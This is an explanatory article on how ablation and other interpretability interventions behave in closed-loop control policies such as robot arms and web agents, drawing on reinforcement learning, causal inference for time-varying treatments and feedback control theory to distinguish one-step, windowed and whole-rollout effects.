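# Interpreting closed-loop control policies: causal interventions whose effects compound over time

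## Policies in a feedback loop and what an ablation does to them

A control policy is a trained network that turns what a machine senses into its next action, repeatedly, until a task ends. Robot arms, game-playing programs and language-model agents that navigate websites all run on such policies. Each action changes the surroundings, which then supply the policy's next input. Engineers call this a closed loop, as opposed to an open loop, in which all the inputs are fixed in advance.

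Interpretability research tries to find out how a trained network produces its outputs. In ablation, one of its standard methods, researchers disable an internal part of the network and measure what changes. In a closed loop, an ablation alters the next action, which in turn alters later inputs, so the measured change can appear late, become disproportionately large or go undetected. Researchers have to allow for this when they design experiments, as do people deciding whether to rely on an explanation, for instance before a robot goes into service.

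### A robot arm and a bowl

When a robot arm has to put a bowl on a plate, the *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the joint angles, the bowl's position and whether the gripper holds the bowl. The policy usually receives less information than that. Its input is an *observation*, here a camera image and the joint readings, and the gripper may hide part of the bowl from the camera. From the observation, the policy computes an *action*, such as moving two centimetres to the left or closing the gripper. The *environment*, meaning the arm's mechanics and everything around it, then moves to a new state, and the camera takes a new picture. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a *policy* as a mapping from states to actions, in the idealised case where the state is fully visible.

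After each action the environment also returns a *reward*, a number that scores the step. In the bowl task it could be 1 when the bowl comes to rest on the plate, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, often with a discount on later ones. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a discount factor of 0.99 per step makes a final reward of 1 worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so a quicker finish scores slightly higher. The *horizon* is the number of steps the task allows, say 200. The *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the policy carries on from there. With this reward and no discount, it equals the chance of success, which is high while the bowl hangs over the plate and close to zero once the bowl has rolled off the table.

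A *rollout*, also called an episode or a trajectory, is one run from a start state to an end. The success rate is the share of rollouts in which the bowl ends up on the plate. Murphy notes that control theory calls the environment the plant and the policy the controller, and uses costs in place of rewards.

Murphy also writes out the probability of a whole rollout, and the formula is worth a look because it shows where an ablation enters. Leaving the rewards aside, and assuming a fully visible state, it is a product:

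p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here s₀ is the start state, a₀ is the first action, π is the policy's probability of choosing an action in a state, and the remaining factors are the environment's probabilities of moving to the next state. An ablation changes only π. But π appears once for every step, and from the second step on, the policy acts on a state that its earlier actions helped to produce.

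### The tools and the single pass they come from

Most of the tools come from work on language models, where the set-up is much simpler because the input text is fixed and there is one output to compare. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The network processes the prompt in one forward pass, from the input through its layers to the output. Each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that later layers take as input.

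A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some fact off a network's activations. It multiplies them by one learned vector for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, a caution that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) applies to probing in general. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports an example in vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Probes easily recovered the instruction from the activations, yet one of these policies, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 96% of rollouts on a set of object-handling tasks when the instruction was blank, compared with 99.2% when it was given.

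Ablation goes further than reading because it changes the network. A component's output can't be left blank, so the researcher has to replace it with something. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on a different input. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), zero is an arbitrary choice because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the component. How much the choice matters depends on the experiment. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), the results of the three methods differed by at most seven points when the experimenters removed the components that a prediction needed. When they kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation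 and 3% with resample ablation.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one layer's activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace that layer's activations with the saved ones, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift suggests that the layer handles the landmark. Ablating the same layer would also disrupt whatever it does for English grammar.

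Grant and colleagues extend the method to whole rollouts and call it activation injection. They record a policy's activations at chosen layers during a successful rollout of one task, then write them, step by step, into a rollout of a second task. With π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, the arm repeated the recorded task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though the camera showed the second task's scene. With the smaller SmolVLA, the figure was 52.1%. Unlike patching on fixed text, injection also breaks the feedback loop at those layers, because the recorded activations come from the old rollout's camera images and nothing the arm does in the new scene can change them.

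Steering pushes a network's behaviour in a chosen direction, whereas ablation removes something from the network. In the basic version, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the researcher adds a vector representing a concept to one layer's activations. The effect varies a great deal with the layer. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried steering on a web agent built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. About a third of the agent's actions named buttons or search boxes that were not among the available actions. Steering along a direction taken from a linear probe corrected 85% of these errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. A small change in how the prompt listed the available actions removed much of the effect. The percentages count single actions, and a task could take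 up to ten page interactions, so they do not translate directly into finished tasks.

Another difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address this. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of mostly zeros, then rebuilds the original activations from the few nonzero entries. In language models, the list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the original, according to Zhang and colleagues. Each entry is a feature, ideally with one recognisable meaning, and each has its own direction in the activations. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edit a robot policy by multiplying a feature by a factor. A factor of zero deletes the feature, a factor between zero and one weakens it, and a factor above one strengthens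 it. They add only the resulting difference to the original activations, which leaves intact whatever the SAE failed to capture.

### How an ablation travels round the loop

Nothing the model writes about the Colosseum comes back to it as input during the experiment. The bowl task is different from the second step onwards. Suppose a researcher zeroes a component that carries the position of the bowl. At the first step the camera image is the same as in an intact run, and the ablation alone accounts for any difference in the action. The arm ends up a centimetre too far to the left. Now the camera image differs too, and so do the activations of the layers that process it, including layers that come before the ablated component and that the researcher never touched. The chain runs:

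component → action → next state → next observation → next activation

and then round again. After a few turns, the difference between the two runs mixes the loss of the component with the response of the healthy parts to a scene they would not otherwise have met. Over many rollouts the altered policy visits some states more often and others less, which is to say that its state distribution shifts. The size of the measured effect therefore depends on whether the ablation lasts for one step or for the whole rollout.

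Aghzal and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to build matched pairs of runs for their web agent. Patching needs a clean run and a second run that differs from it in one controlled respect. To create the second run, they took steps at which the agent had chosen a valid action and deleted that action from the list of options, hoping the agent would invent one. It did so in 38% of cases. The two runs then moved on to different pages, so they were no longer comparable after a single step. Live websites are a hard case because an experimenter cannot reset them at will. With a simulated robot, an experimenter can start both runs from an identical scene, but the scenes will still diverge once the robot's actions differ.

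The loop also makes it hard to judge an intervention from a single action. A motor command of a few millimetres means little until many more commands have followed it, whereas a word such as "Paris" has a meaning as soon as it appears. Jin and colleagues add that a changed action alone does not show whether an effect is meaningful or just noise. Grant and colleagues therefore use more than 420,000 complete rollouts as the ground truth for claims about mechanism.

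### Memory as a second route

An intervention can also affect later steps through the policy's record of the past, without passing through the environment. Policies need such a record because many observations are ambiguous. Murphy points out that the same view of a door may fit many places in a building, each of which calls for a different action. The simplest solution is to give the policy the last few camera frames together. A recurrent network passes a set of internal numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Language-model agents keep their record as text, in a context window that holds earlier pages and actions.

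Any of these records can carry the effect of an ablation into later steps. If the researcher zeroes a component at step one, the altered activations may change what a recurrent network stores, and the network uses those stored values at step two even if the arm has not moved and the camera image is the same. This adds a second causal chain, shorter than the one above, that runs from component to memory to next activation. In a policy without memory, the researcher can undo the intervention by restoring the component and putting the arm and the bowl back where they were, but in a recurrent policy the hidden state has to be restored as well.

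Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used this route deliberately in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and each of its three recurrent layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. They changed the agent's path over entire episodes by adding a probe's vector to the numbers for selected squares. They repeated these edits at every step, stopping some once the agent or the box had passed the edited square, so the experiment does not show how long a single edit would have lasted in memory.

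### Delay, amplification and masking

Delay means that the cause lies well before the first visible difference. The arm's grip, for example, could be slightly too shallow but do no harm until the bowl tilts on the way to the plate. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a companion position paper by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, warns of the same problem in language-model agents. Several steps can run properly after a wrong decision, so a researcher who analyses the step at which the failure appears may be looking in the wrong place.

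Amplification occurs when a small difference grows because of how the surroundings respond to it, as when someone leaves home two minutes late, misses the only bus and arrives an hour late. Jin and colleagues saw an extreme case in OpenVLA, an openly available robot policy. They replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, which captured at least 99.8% of the variation at two of the layers they tried. The success rate fell from 68% to almost zero. OpenVLA expresses each action as seven tokens and picks each token from 256 bins, so a slight error can push a value into the wrong bin, and such errors compound over the steps. Most failed rollouts ended in a stall, in which the policy issued a command close to zero, the arm hardly moved, the camera image stayed the same, and the policy issued the same command again. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept a success rate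 of at least 95% under the same treatment. The success rate alone cannot show how much of OpenVLA's failure came from the first wrong commands and how much from the feedback loop, but the stall could not continue without the loop.

Feedback can also mask an ablation's effect. If somebody leaves a window open in winter, the thermostat turns up the heating, and the room stays at twenty degrees but uses more fuel. The effect of an ablation that nudges the arm to the left can disappear in the same way, because the next camera image shows the offset and the rest of the policy corrects it. The bowl arrives a little later, but the success rate does not change. Memory can hide an intervention too. When Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the list of available actions with random noise, the web agent's choice changed only where the list was the sole source of the value it needed. In half of the valid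 steps, the agent had already used the same value earlier in the task and recovered it from its action history.

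## Stating which effect is to be measured

In a closed loop, "the effect of ablating X" can mean at least four quantities, and for the same component one can be several times as large as another. Epidemiologists face the same ambiguity with drugs that patients take for months or years. Hernán and Robins explain in *Causal Inference* (2020) that a treatment which varies over time has no single average effect, only effects of one stated schedule compared with another, such as "always treat" compared with "never treat". If a researcher can switch a component off or leave it on at each of 200 steps, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible schedules, but most questions about ablations need only a few of them.

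### Four quantities

Let π be the intact policy, V its value function, and π′ the same network with the component ablated. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, whichever policy chose a, and following π afterward.

The *change in action on fixed states* is the average distance between the outputs of π and π′ over a set of states chosen beforehand, such as the scenes in a few hundred recorded rollouts. For a robot arm, the distance might be in centimetres. It measures the component's contribution to the policy's immediate response. Because the environment plays no part, this effect can be computed without a simulator, but it doesn't show how much the change harms performance. A three-centimetre error is harmless in mid-air but may make the task fail at the edge of the plate.

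The *one-step effect* puts a price on the change. The altered policy chooses one action in state s, and the intact policy acts from then on:

δ(s) = average of Q(s, a) over the actions a that π′ chooses in s, minus V(s)

Researchers in reinforcement learning call Q(s, a) − V(s) the *advantage* of action a. For an ablation, δ(s) is usually negative, and its size is the one-step loss. This loss shows how much a momentary failure of the component in state s would matter if everything worked normally afterwards. To measure it, researchers must be able to restart the environment from s.

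To measure the *windowed effect*, a researcher runs the altered policy for a window of k steps, for instance while the gripper closes, and then switches to the intact policy. The researcher can move the window to find out which phase of the task depends on the component, or lengthen it to see how quickly the damage builds up.

The *whole-rollout effect* is J(π′) − J(π), where J is the expected return from the start of the task. In the bowl task, without a discount, this is the difference between the two policies' success rates. It measures how much better or worse the policy would do without the component.

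### From one step to the whole rollout

An exact formula connects the one-step and whole-rollout effects. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it while looking for safe ways to improve a policy, but it holds for any two policies, so the second can just as well be a damaged copy of the first. For a task with T steps and no discount, the *performance difference lemma* reads:

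J(π′) − J(π) = expected value of δ(s₀) + δ(s₁) + … + δ(s_{T−1}), where π′ produces the states

The proof takes a few lines. Run the altered policy, and at each step write down

r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

This is the reward just received, plus what the intact policy could expect from the new state, minus what it could have expected from the old one. On average it equals δ(s_t), because Q(s, a) is by definition the expected reward plus the expected V of the next state. Now add up all the steps. Each V between the start and the end appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel and leave

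(r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}) + V(s_T) − V(s₀)

V(s_T) is zero because the task is over. This leaves the altered policy's return minus the intact policy's expected return from the same start, and the average of this difference is the whole-rollout effect.

Kakade and Langford use a discount factor γ and no fixed end. The right-hand side then becomes 1/(1 − γ) times the average of δ(s), with each state weighted by its discounted frequency of visits under the altered policy. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) shows the same cancellation for this case.

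The state in the lemma must contain everything that affects what happens next. If the task has a deadline, that includes the number of steps left. If the policy is recurrent, it also includes the hidden state, and the network's update to the hidden state counts as part of its action.

The lemma averages over the states that the altered policy visits, which the intact policy may visit rarely or never. Computing δ on intact rollouts, which researchers usually have plenty of already, can therefore miss those states. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch", and it remains even when only a small part of the policy is altered. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) derives a version of the lemma for policies that differ in a single component of their action, and that version also uses states from the altered policy.

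### An example with two states

Suppose a policy is always either on track or off track. A step earns a reward of 1 if it ends on track and 0 if it ends off track. The intact policy never slips off track, and if someone puts it off track, it recovers in one step. The ablated policy slips off track with probability 0.1 per step and recovers with probability 0.2 per step.

A single ablated step that starts on track ends off track with probability 0.1. The intact policy then recovers at once, so the expected one-step loss is 0.1. Off track, an intact step always recovers, but an ablated step fails to with probability 0.8, so the expected one-step loss is 0.8.

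In a long run of the ablated policy, slips and recoveries have to balance. This happens when it spends two thirds of its time on track and one third off track, since 2/3 × 0.1 = 1/3 × 0.2. The lemma then gives the loss per step:

2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.333

The rewards confirm this, because the intact policy earns 1 per step and the ablated policy earns 2/3, a loss of 1/3 per step. But intact rollouts contain only on-track states, where the average one-step loss is 0.1, less than a third of the true loss. Recording more intact rollouts would not help, because none would include the state where the ablation causes most of the loss.

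Windowed effects fall in between. If the run starts on track, the chance of being off track after t ablated steps is (1 − 0.7ᵗ)/3, which gives 0.1, 0.17 and 0.219 for the first three steps. The total loss from a window is the sum of these chances. The loss is 0.1 for a one-step window and 2.58 for a ten-step window, well above the 1.0 that ten times the one-step loss would give. Experiments that suppress a component briefly and experiments that suppress it throughout can therefore give different estimates of its importance that are both correct.

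The intact-state average does work for small changes. Kakade and Langford consider a mixed policy that follows π′ with probability α at each step and π otherwise. They show that its performance changes in proportion to α times the intact-state average, plus an error that shrinks with α². In the two-state example the exact loss per step is 0.1α/(1 − 0.7α):

| Share of steps ablated (α) | Estimate from intact states | True loss per step |
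|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.333 |

Here α is how often the ablation happens. Weakening a component to half its strength is a different intervention, and the table does not apply to it.

Adding up one-step losses can also overstate the total loss. Suppose that a robot has to grasp a bowl and then place it, with no second attempt at either. The intact policy never fails, and the ablated one fails at each stage with probability 0.6. The one-step loss measured on intact rollouts is therefore 0.6 at each stage, and the sum implies that the success rate falls by 120 percentage points, which is impossible. The ablated policy reaches the placement in only 40% of rollouts, so the real loss is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84.

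Grouping the data by camera image instead of by state adds another difficulty, because the same image can correspond to different mixtures of states under different policies. When the gripper hides the bowl, for example, an intact policy is probably holding it, while an ablated policy may have dropped it. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) applies the lemma to policies that see only part of the state and ignores this dependence on the policy, but warns that the shortcut may not be valid in general. It is valid in that paper because the underlying task is classification, where the predicted label doesn't affect which example comes next.

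### Treatments that change over time

Medical statisticians have dealt with the same loop since the 1980s. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* describes it in the treatment of HIV. Until 2016, doctors started antiretroviral therapy only when a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, had dropped below a threshold. The therapy raised the count, and the count guided later decisions about therapy. In an ablation study, ablation at a given step corresponds to treatment in a given month, and the state corresponds to the CD4 count.

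Hernán and Robins use an invented two-month trial of 32,000 patients to show what goes wrong. The treatment has no effect on any patient's health. In the first month, each patient gets the drug with probability 0.5. In the second month, the probability is 0.8 for patients with a low CD4 count and 0.4 for those with a high count. Unmeasured damage to the immune system affects both the CD4 count and the patient's later health.

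| First month | CD4 count in second month | Share of that group | Mean health score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | High | 25% | 84 |
| Untreated | Low | 75% | 52 |
| Treated | High | 50% | 76 |
| Treated | Low | 50% | 44 |

Within each row, the second month's treatment makes no difference. Patients treated in both months nevertheless average 54.7 and patients never treated average 68.0, so the drug seems to lower the outcome by 13.3 points. This comparison is biased because patients with low CD4 counts were more likely to get the second treatment. The usual remedy, comparing patients with the same CD4 count, is also wrong here, as it gives a loss of 8 points at both levels (76 against 84, and 44 against 52). The drug raises CD4 counts, so someone whose count is low despite the drug probably has a more damaged immune system than someone whose count is low without it. Matching on the count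 therefore compares sicker treated patients with healthier untreated ones.

*Chapter 24 Time-varying confounding* points out that if the count itself affects health, matching on it also blocks the part of the treatment's effect that works through the count.

Researchers can easily make the same mistake with robots. Suppose half of the start scenes are easy and half are hard. The intact policy always grasps the bowl, while the ablated policy always grasps it in easy scenes but in only 20% of hard ones. Once the bowl is in the gripper, both policies place it successfully in 95% of easy scenes and 50% of hard ones. A researcher who wants to study placement alone might keep only the rollouts with a successful grasp. Among these, the intact policy places the bowl 72.5% of the time and the ablated policy 87.5%. The ablation seems to improve placement by 15 percentage points only because its failed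 grasps remove most of the hard scenes from the sample.

### The g-formula

Robins published a solution in 1986, the *g-formula*. For two time points, the expected outcome under a schedule (a₀, a₁) is

Σ over l of E[Y | a₀, l, a₁] × P(l | a₀)

where Y is the outcome and l is the state in between. The analyst still looks at each state separately, but then weights the results by how often the schedule itself leads to that state. In the invented trial, "never treat" gives 84 × 0.25 + 52 × 0.75 = 60 and "always treat" gives 76 × 0.5 + 44 × 0.5 = 60. The difference is zero, as it should be.

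The weights matter for the same reason as in the performance difference lemma. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* gives an example in which the true risk without treatment is 0.66. An analyst gets this figure by weighting by the state frequencies among people untreated in the first period, 60% of whom are in the high-risk state. Weighting by the frequencies in the whole cohort, where 48% are in that state, gives 0.59.

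With more time points, the formula gains one such probability for each step. Hernán and Robins suggest thinking of it as a simulation that applies the scheduled treatment, draws the next state, and repeats. A rollout of an ablated policy does this, so a researcher with a simulator can measure the whole-rollout effect without the formula. The formula is useful when the researcher has only logs, for example from a real robot whose component was on at some steps and off at others.

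Logs have to meet three conditions before they can answer the question:

- *Sequential exchangeability*: at each step, whether the ablation was on may depend on the recorded history but not on any unrecorded cause of the outcome. Randomising the ablation at each step guarantees this.
- *Positivity*: every state that the schedule can lead to must occur in the logs together with the setting that the schedule prescribes there. Logs of the intact policy in the two-state example fail this test.
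- *Consistency*: the ablation in the logs must be the one in the question. Logs of zero ablation do not answer a question about mean ablation.

Trials of health apps randomise in this way, with the app deciding by chance, hundreds of times per participant, whether to send a prompt. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) defines the effect of one prompt on an outcome at the end of the trial by comparing sending it with not sending it at one decision point, while the trial's usual random rule applies before and afterwards. In data from HeartSteps, a trial of prompts to be more active, earlier prompts had a larger effect on habits at the end than later ones did. Qian contrasts this measure with Robins's older "blip" effect, which assumes no further treatment after the decision point. The one-step effect of an ablation is a blip effect in this sense, since the component stays intact afterwards.

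The choice between the two changes the measured value. If an experimenter ablates the two-state policy at random on half of all steps, the harm from one extra ablated step on track rises from 0.1 to 0.154, because the policy that has to repair a slip is itself ablated half of the time. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) notes that such effects depend on the trial's randomisation rule and do not compare treating always with treating never. *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (2022) observes that the effect reduces to an ordinary treatment effect only where the outcome depends on the latest action alone. A language model completing a single fixed prompt is such a case.

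### Effects through later states

An ablation's effect comes partly from worse choices in a given situation and partly from ending up in worse situations. The one-step effect does not separate the two, because the intact policy continues from the state the altered action produced. Qian gives the arithmetic for a trial with two decision points. If the first treatment adds β directly to the outcome and raises the chance of an intermediate event by ρ, and that event adds γ to the outcome, the total effect is β + γρ.

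Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis*, separate the immediate and delayed parts of the effect on the reward at a single step t. For the immediate part, they run the altered policy until t and then compare what the altered and intact policies do at t. For the delayed part, they have the intact policy act at t and compare the states that the two policies would have reached by then. When they applied this method to phone notifications meant to improve the mood of medical interns, the delayed effects dominated and the immediate ones were not significant.

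The two-state example shows that the split depends on a choice. These are the average rewards per step in the long run:

| | Intact policy acts | Ablated policy acts |
|---|---|---|
| States from intact rollouts | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| States from ablated rollouts | 1.0 | 0.667 |

Under Ge and colleagues' definitions, the whole loss of 0.333 is immediate, because an intact policy recovers in one step from any state the ablated policy has reached. A researcher could equally measure the immediate part on the states the intact policy visits, which makes it 0.1 and attributes the remaining 0.233 to the change in states. Both splits add up to the total, but they differ because the ablation does more harm off track than on track, and that extra harm occurs only when the bad state and the bad policy are combined. Reporting all four cells (each policy on each set of states) avoids having to choose between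 the splits.

An effect is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions are enough to determine it. Ge and colleagues prove that both parts are identifiable from logs under conditions like the three above, in a model where the current state contains everything relevant about the past.

If a policy has no memory, an ablation at step one can affect the bowl's final position only through the scene at step two, so there is no direct effect on the final outcome to measure. In a recurrent policy, the ablation can also act through the hidden state. To measure this second effect for a single ablated step, a researcher can keep the altered hidden state, reset the scene to what it would have been without the ablation, and let the intact policy continue.

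A route that starts later, such as the effect through the hidden state at step ten, is harder to isolate. The scene at step two influences that hidden state, but it also influences the outcome in other ways. Calculating the effect therefore requires using the altered scene for its influence on the hidden state and the unaltered scene for its other influences on the outcome. Statisticians call such a variable a *recanting witness*, and almost every intermediate state in a closed loop is one. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved that, with no hidden variables and independent sources of randomness, the effect along a route is identifiable exactly when there is no recanting witness. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) confirms that observed data are generally not enough to identify the effect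 when an earlier treatment has changed such a variable.

In medicine this is a fundamental barrier, because no patient lives through both the treated and the untreated history. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) says that the usual assumption about the two histories cannot be verified, even in principle, without making other assumptions that are equally problematic. A simulator removes the barrier because the researcher can run both histories from the same start with the same random numbers, copy the hidden state at step ten from the ablated run into the intact one, and continue the intact run from there.

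On a real robot, it may be possible to split the ablation in two, with one version blocking the component's influence on the motor command and the other blocking its influence on memory. This follows the idea in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) of replacing one treatment with several, each acting along its own path. Such a split is often only hypothetical with patients, but in a neural network the researcher can cut the connections separately.

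### From question to quantity

*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* blames much of the confusion in mediation research on people who fit statistical models before they have defined what they want to know. For an ablation, the research question usually settles the choice:

| Research question | Quantity | What the experiment requires |
|---|---|---|
| What does the component add to the response to this scene? | Change in action on fixed states | Recorded inputs |
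| Would a brief failure at this moment matter? | One-step effect | Restarts from a chosen state |
| In which phase does the task depend on the component? | Windowed effect at several positions | A switch that works during a rollout |
| Can the policy do the task without the component? | Whole-rollout effect | Full rollouts with the ablation on |
| Does the harm come from worse choices or worse situations? | The four combinations of states and policies | States from both kinds of rollout, and both policies run on each |
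| Does the harm travel through memory or through the scene? | Effect along one route | A simulator with shared random numbers, or separate ablations for each route |

Some claims need more than one row. To show that a component matters only during the grasp, a researcher needs a large windowed effect in that phase and small ones in the others. To show that the policy computes something but can do without it, they need both a clear change in action and a whole-rollout effect close to zero.

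## Predicting what feedback will do to an intervention

Feedback can reduce or amplify a change in action before it affects the outcome. Control theory predicts which will happen from a few properties of the loop, so an experimenter who can estimate them knows before the first rollout whether to expect a small effect, a late one or a collapse. Knowing the ablated part alone is not enough to predict the effect. Cowan, Ankaralı and colleagues (2014) explain in *Feedback Control as a Framework for Understanding Tradeoffs in Biology* that feedback can turn unstable parts into a stable system, fragile parts into a robust one and slow parts into a fast one.

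### How much of an effect gets through

Suppose that a robot arm has to hold its gripper at height r, and that y is the actual height. The policy responds to the error, r − y, with a command that moves the gripper. The *loop gain* L is the number of centimetres the gripper rises for each centimetre of error, once the policy and the arm have both responded. Something else, such as a heavy bowl, shifts the gripper by d. When everything has settled,

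y = L(r − y) + d

and solving for y gives

y = L/(1 + L) × r + 1/(1 + L) × d

The factor in front of d is the *sensitivity function*, S = 1/(1 + L). Engineers call the factor in front of r the complementary sensitivity, T, because S + T = 1. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) describes S as the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without it.

With a loop gain of L = 9, the gripper reaches 0.90 of the requested height, and 0.10 of any disturbance remains. If an ablation halves the loop gain to 4.5, tracking falls only to 0.82, a loss of 9%, but the error left by a disturbance rises from 0.10 to 0.18, an increase of 82%. A researcher who tests only whether the gripper reaches the requested height will think the component unimportant, but hanging a weight on the arm would reveal its effect.

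Åström shows that, for small changes, the percentage change in T is S times the percentage change in the altered part of the loop. By the same calculus, the percentage change in S is −T times the percentage change in that part. At L = 9, weakening a part by 1% therefore reduces tracking by 0.1% and increases the remaining disturbance by 0.9%. Tracking tests reveal less about a loop's parts when the loop works better.

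The effect of an ablation also depends on where it acts. If it adds a constant offset to the motor command, the offset acts like the heavy bowl, and only the fraction S remains. If it shifts the policy's internal estimate of the height, the policy corrects an error that does not exist, and the gripper moves by T times the shift. With L = 9, an offset in the command that would move the gripper 5 cm without feedback moves it 0.5 cm, whereas a 5 cm shift in the estimated height moves it 4.5 cm. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) gives a household example of the second case, in which a candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder. An ablation close to the motor output is therefore easier to miss than an equally large one in the layers that encode the position.

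In practice, L depends on how fast a disturbance changes, since neither the policy nor the arm responds at once. It is usually large for slow disturbances and close to zero for very fast ones, where S is close to 1 and feedback makes almost no difference. At speeds in between, S often exceeds 1 because the correction arrives so late that it adds to the error. Engineers cannot eliminate this range in most loops. If the parts of the loop are stable by themselves and its gain falls off quickly enough at high frequencies, the logarithm of |S| integrates to zero over all frequencies, a result known as Bode's integral. Åström compares this to a water bed, which rises in one place when someone pushes it down in another. If some of the parts are unstable, the integral is above zero, so amplification outweighs suppression. An ablation that shifts every action by the same amount may therefore have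 no lasting effect, while the effect of one that shifts actions by a similar amount but in a different direction at each step may grow.

Delay raises the minimum peak of S for any system that is unstable without control. If a deviation grows at rate p per second and corrections come τ seconds late, the peak is at least e^(pτ). For a half-metre stick balanced upright, p is about 4.4, so the minimum is 1.4 with a lag of 0.07 seconds and 2.5 with a lag three times as long. An ablation that forces a policy to rely on older camera frames would raise the minimum by adding delay.

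### Why a constant bias can vanish

Some controllers respond to the accumulated error instead of the current one, which engineers call *integral action*. Suppose the policy adds half of the current error to its previous command at each step:

u(t+1) = u(t) + 0.5 × e(t)

The height is u + b, where b is a constant bias that an ablation introduced. If the loop comes to rest, u has stopped changing, which is possible only when the error e is zero, whatever the size of b. Åström notes that the argument also holds for nonlinear systems, as long as the loop is stable.

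If b is 4 cm, the error shrinks from 4 cm to 2, 1 and 0.5 cm, and after seven steps it is about a third of a millimetre. A researcher can see the effect clearly by measuring the height over the first three steps, but will miss it by measuring only at the end of the rollout. The command also stays 4 cm lower than before for as long as the ablation lasts. Feedback can fully cancel the error only if the motors have enough range. If they can lower the gripper by only 3 cm, 1 cm of the error remains.

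The accumulation also has to happen before the point where the bias enters. Many robot policies output small movements, which the arm adds up into a position, so the accumulation comes after the command. If such a policy commands a movement of k times the error and an ablation adds b to every command, the arm comes to rest where the two cancel, at an error of b/k. Kennaway simulates such a loop and finds the same leftover error. A policy without memory cannot accumulate past errors, so it can reduce an offset in its own commands but will not generally remove it.

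### When corrections become too weak

Consider a system in which deviations grow by 20% per step unless something corrects them, such as a tray that tips further the more it has already tipped:

x(t+1) = 1.2 × x(t) + u(t)

The policy pushes back in proportion to the deviation, u = −kx, so each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − k. Starting from 1 mm, this gives:

| Strength of correction (k) | Factor per step | Deviation after 10 steps | Deviation after 50 steps |
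|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.001 mm | practically 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.35 mm | 0.005 mm |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 mm | 117 mm |

An ablation that reduces k from 0.7 to 0.3 removes more than half of the correction, but deviations still die out. Reducing k by another 0.2, to 0.1, makes them grow 117-fold in 50 steps. The threshold is k = 0.2, where the factor is 1. An ablation can therefore have a small effect up to a certain strength and a catastrophic one beyond it, so a test at half strength does not predict the result at full strength. Similarly, ablating components one at a time does not predict the effect of ablating them together. If two components each contribute 0.3 to a k of 0.7, ablating either one leaves a factor of 0.8 and a stable tray, but ablating both raises the factor to 1.1, and deviations grow.

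Making the correction stronger can also cause a collapse. Above k = 2.2 the factor is below −1, so the tray overshoots at every step and tips further each time. Someone who steers a policy by amplifying a feature may exceed this limit.

The effect of a constant push shows how close the loop is to the threshold. If something adds 1 mm to the deviation at every step, the tray settles at 2 mm with k = 0.7, at 10 mm with k = 0.3 and at 100 mm with k = 0.21. The success rate may stay at 100% through most of this range if the task tolerates a few centimetres. Åström also gives a general formula for the margin: a loop remains stable if the relative change in one of its parts is stable and smaller than 1/|T| at every frequency. In the tray example with k = 0.7, |T| peaks at 1.4, so k can be cut by 71%, to 0.2. For increases, the formula is stricter than necessary, since it permits only k = 1.2 although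 the tray remains stable up to 2.2.

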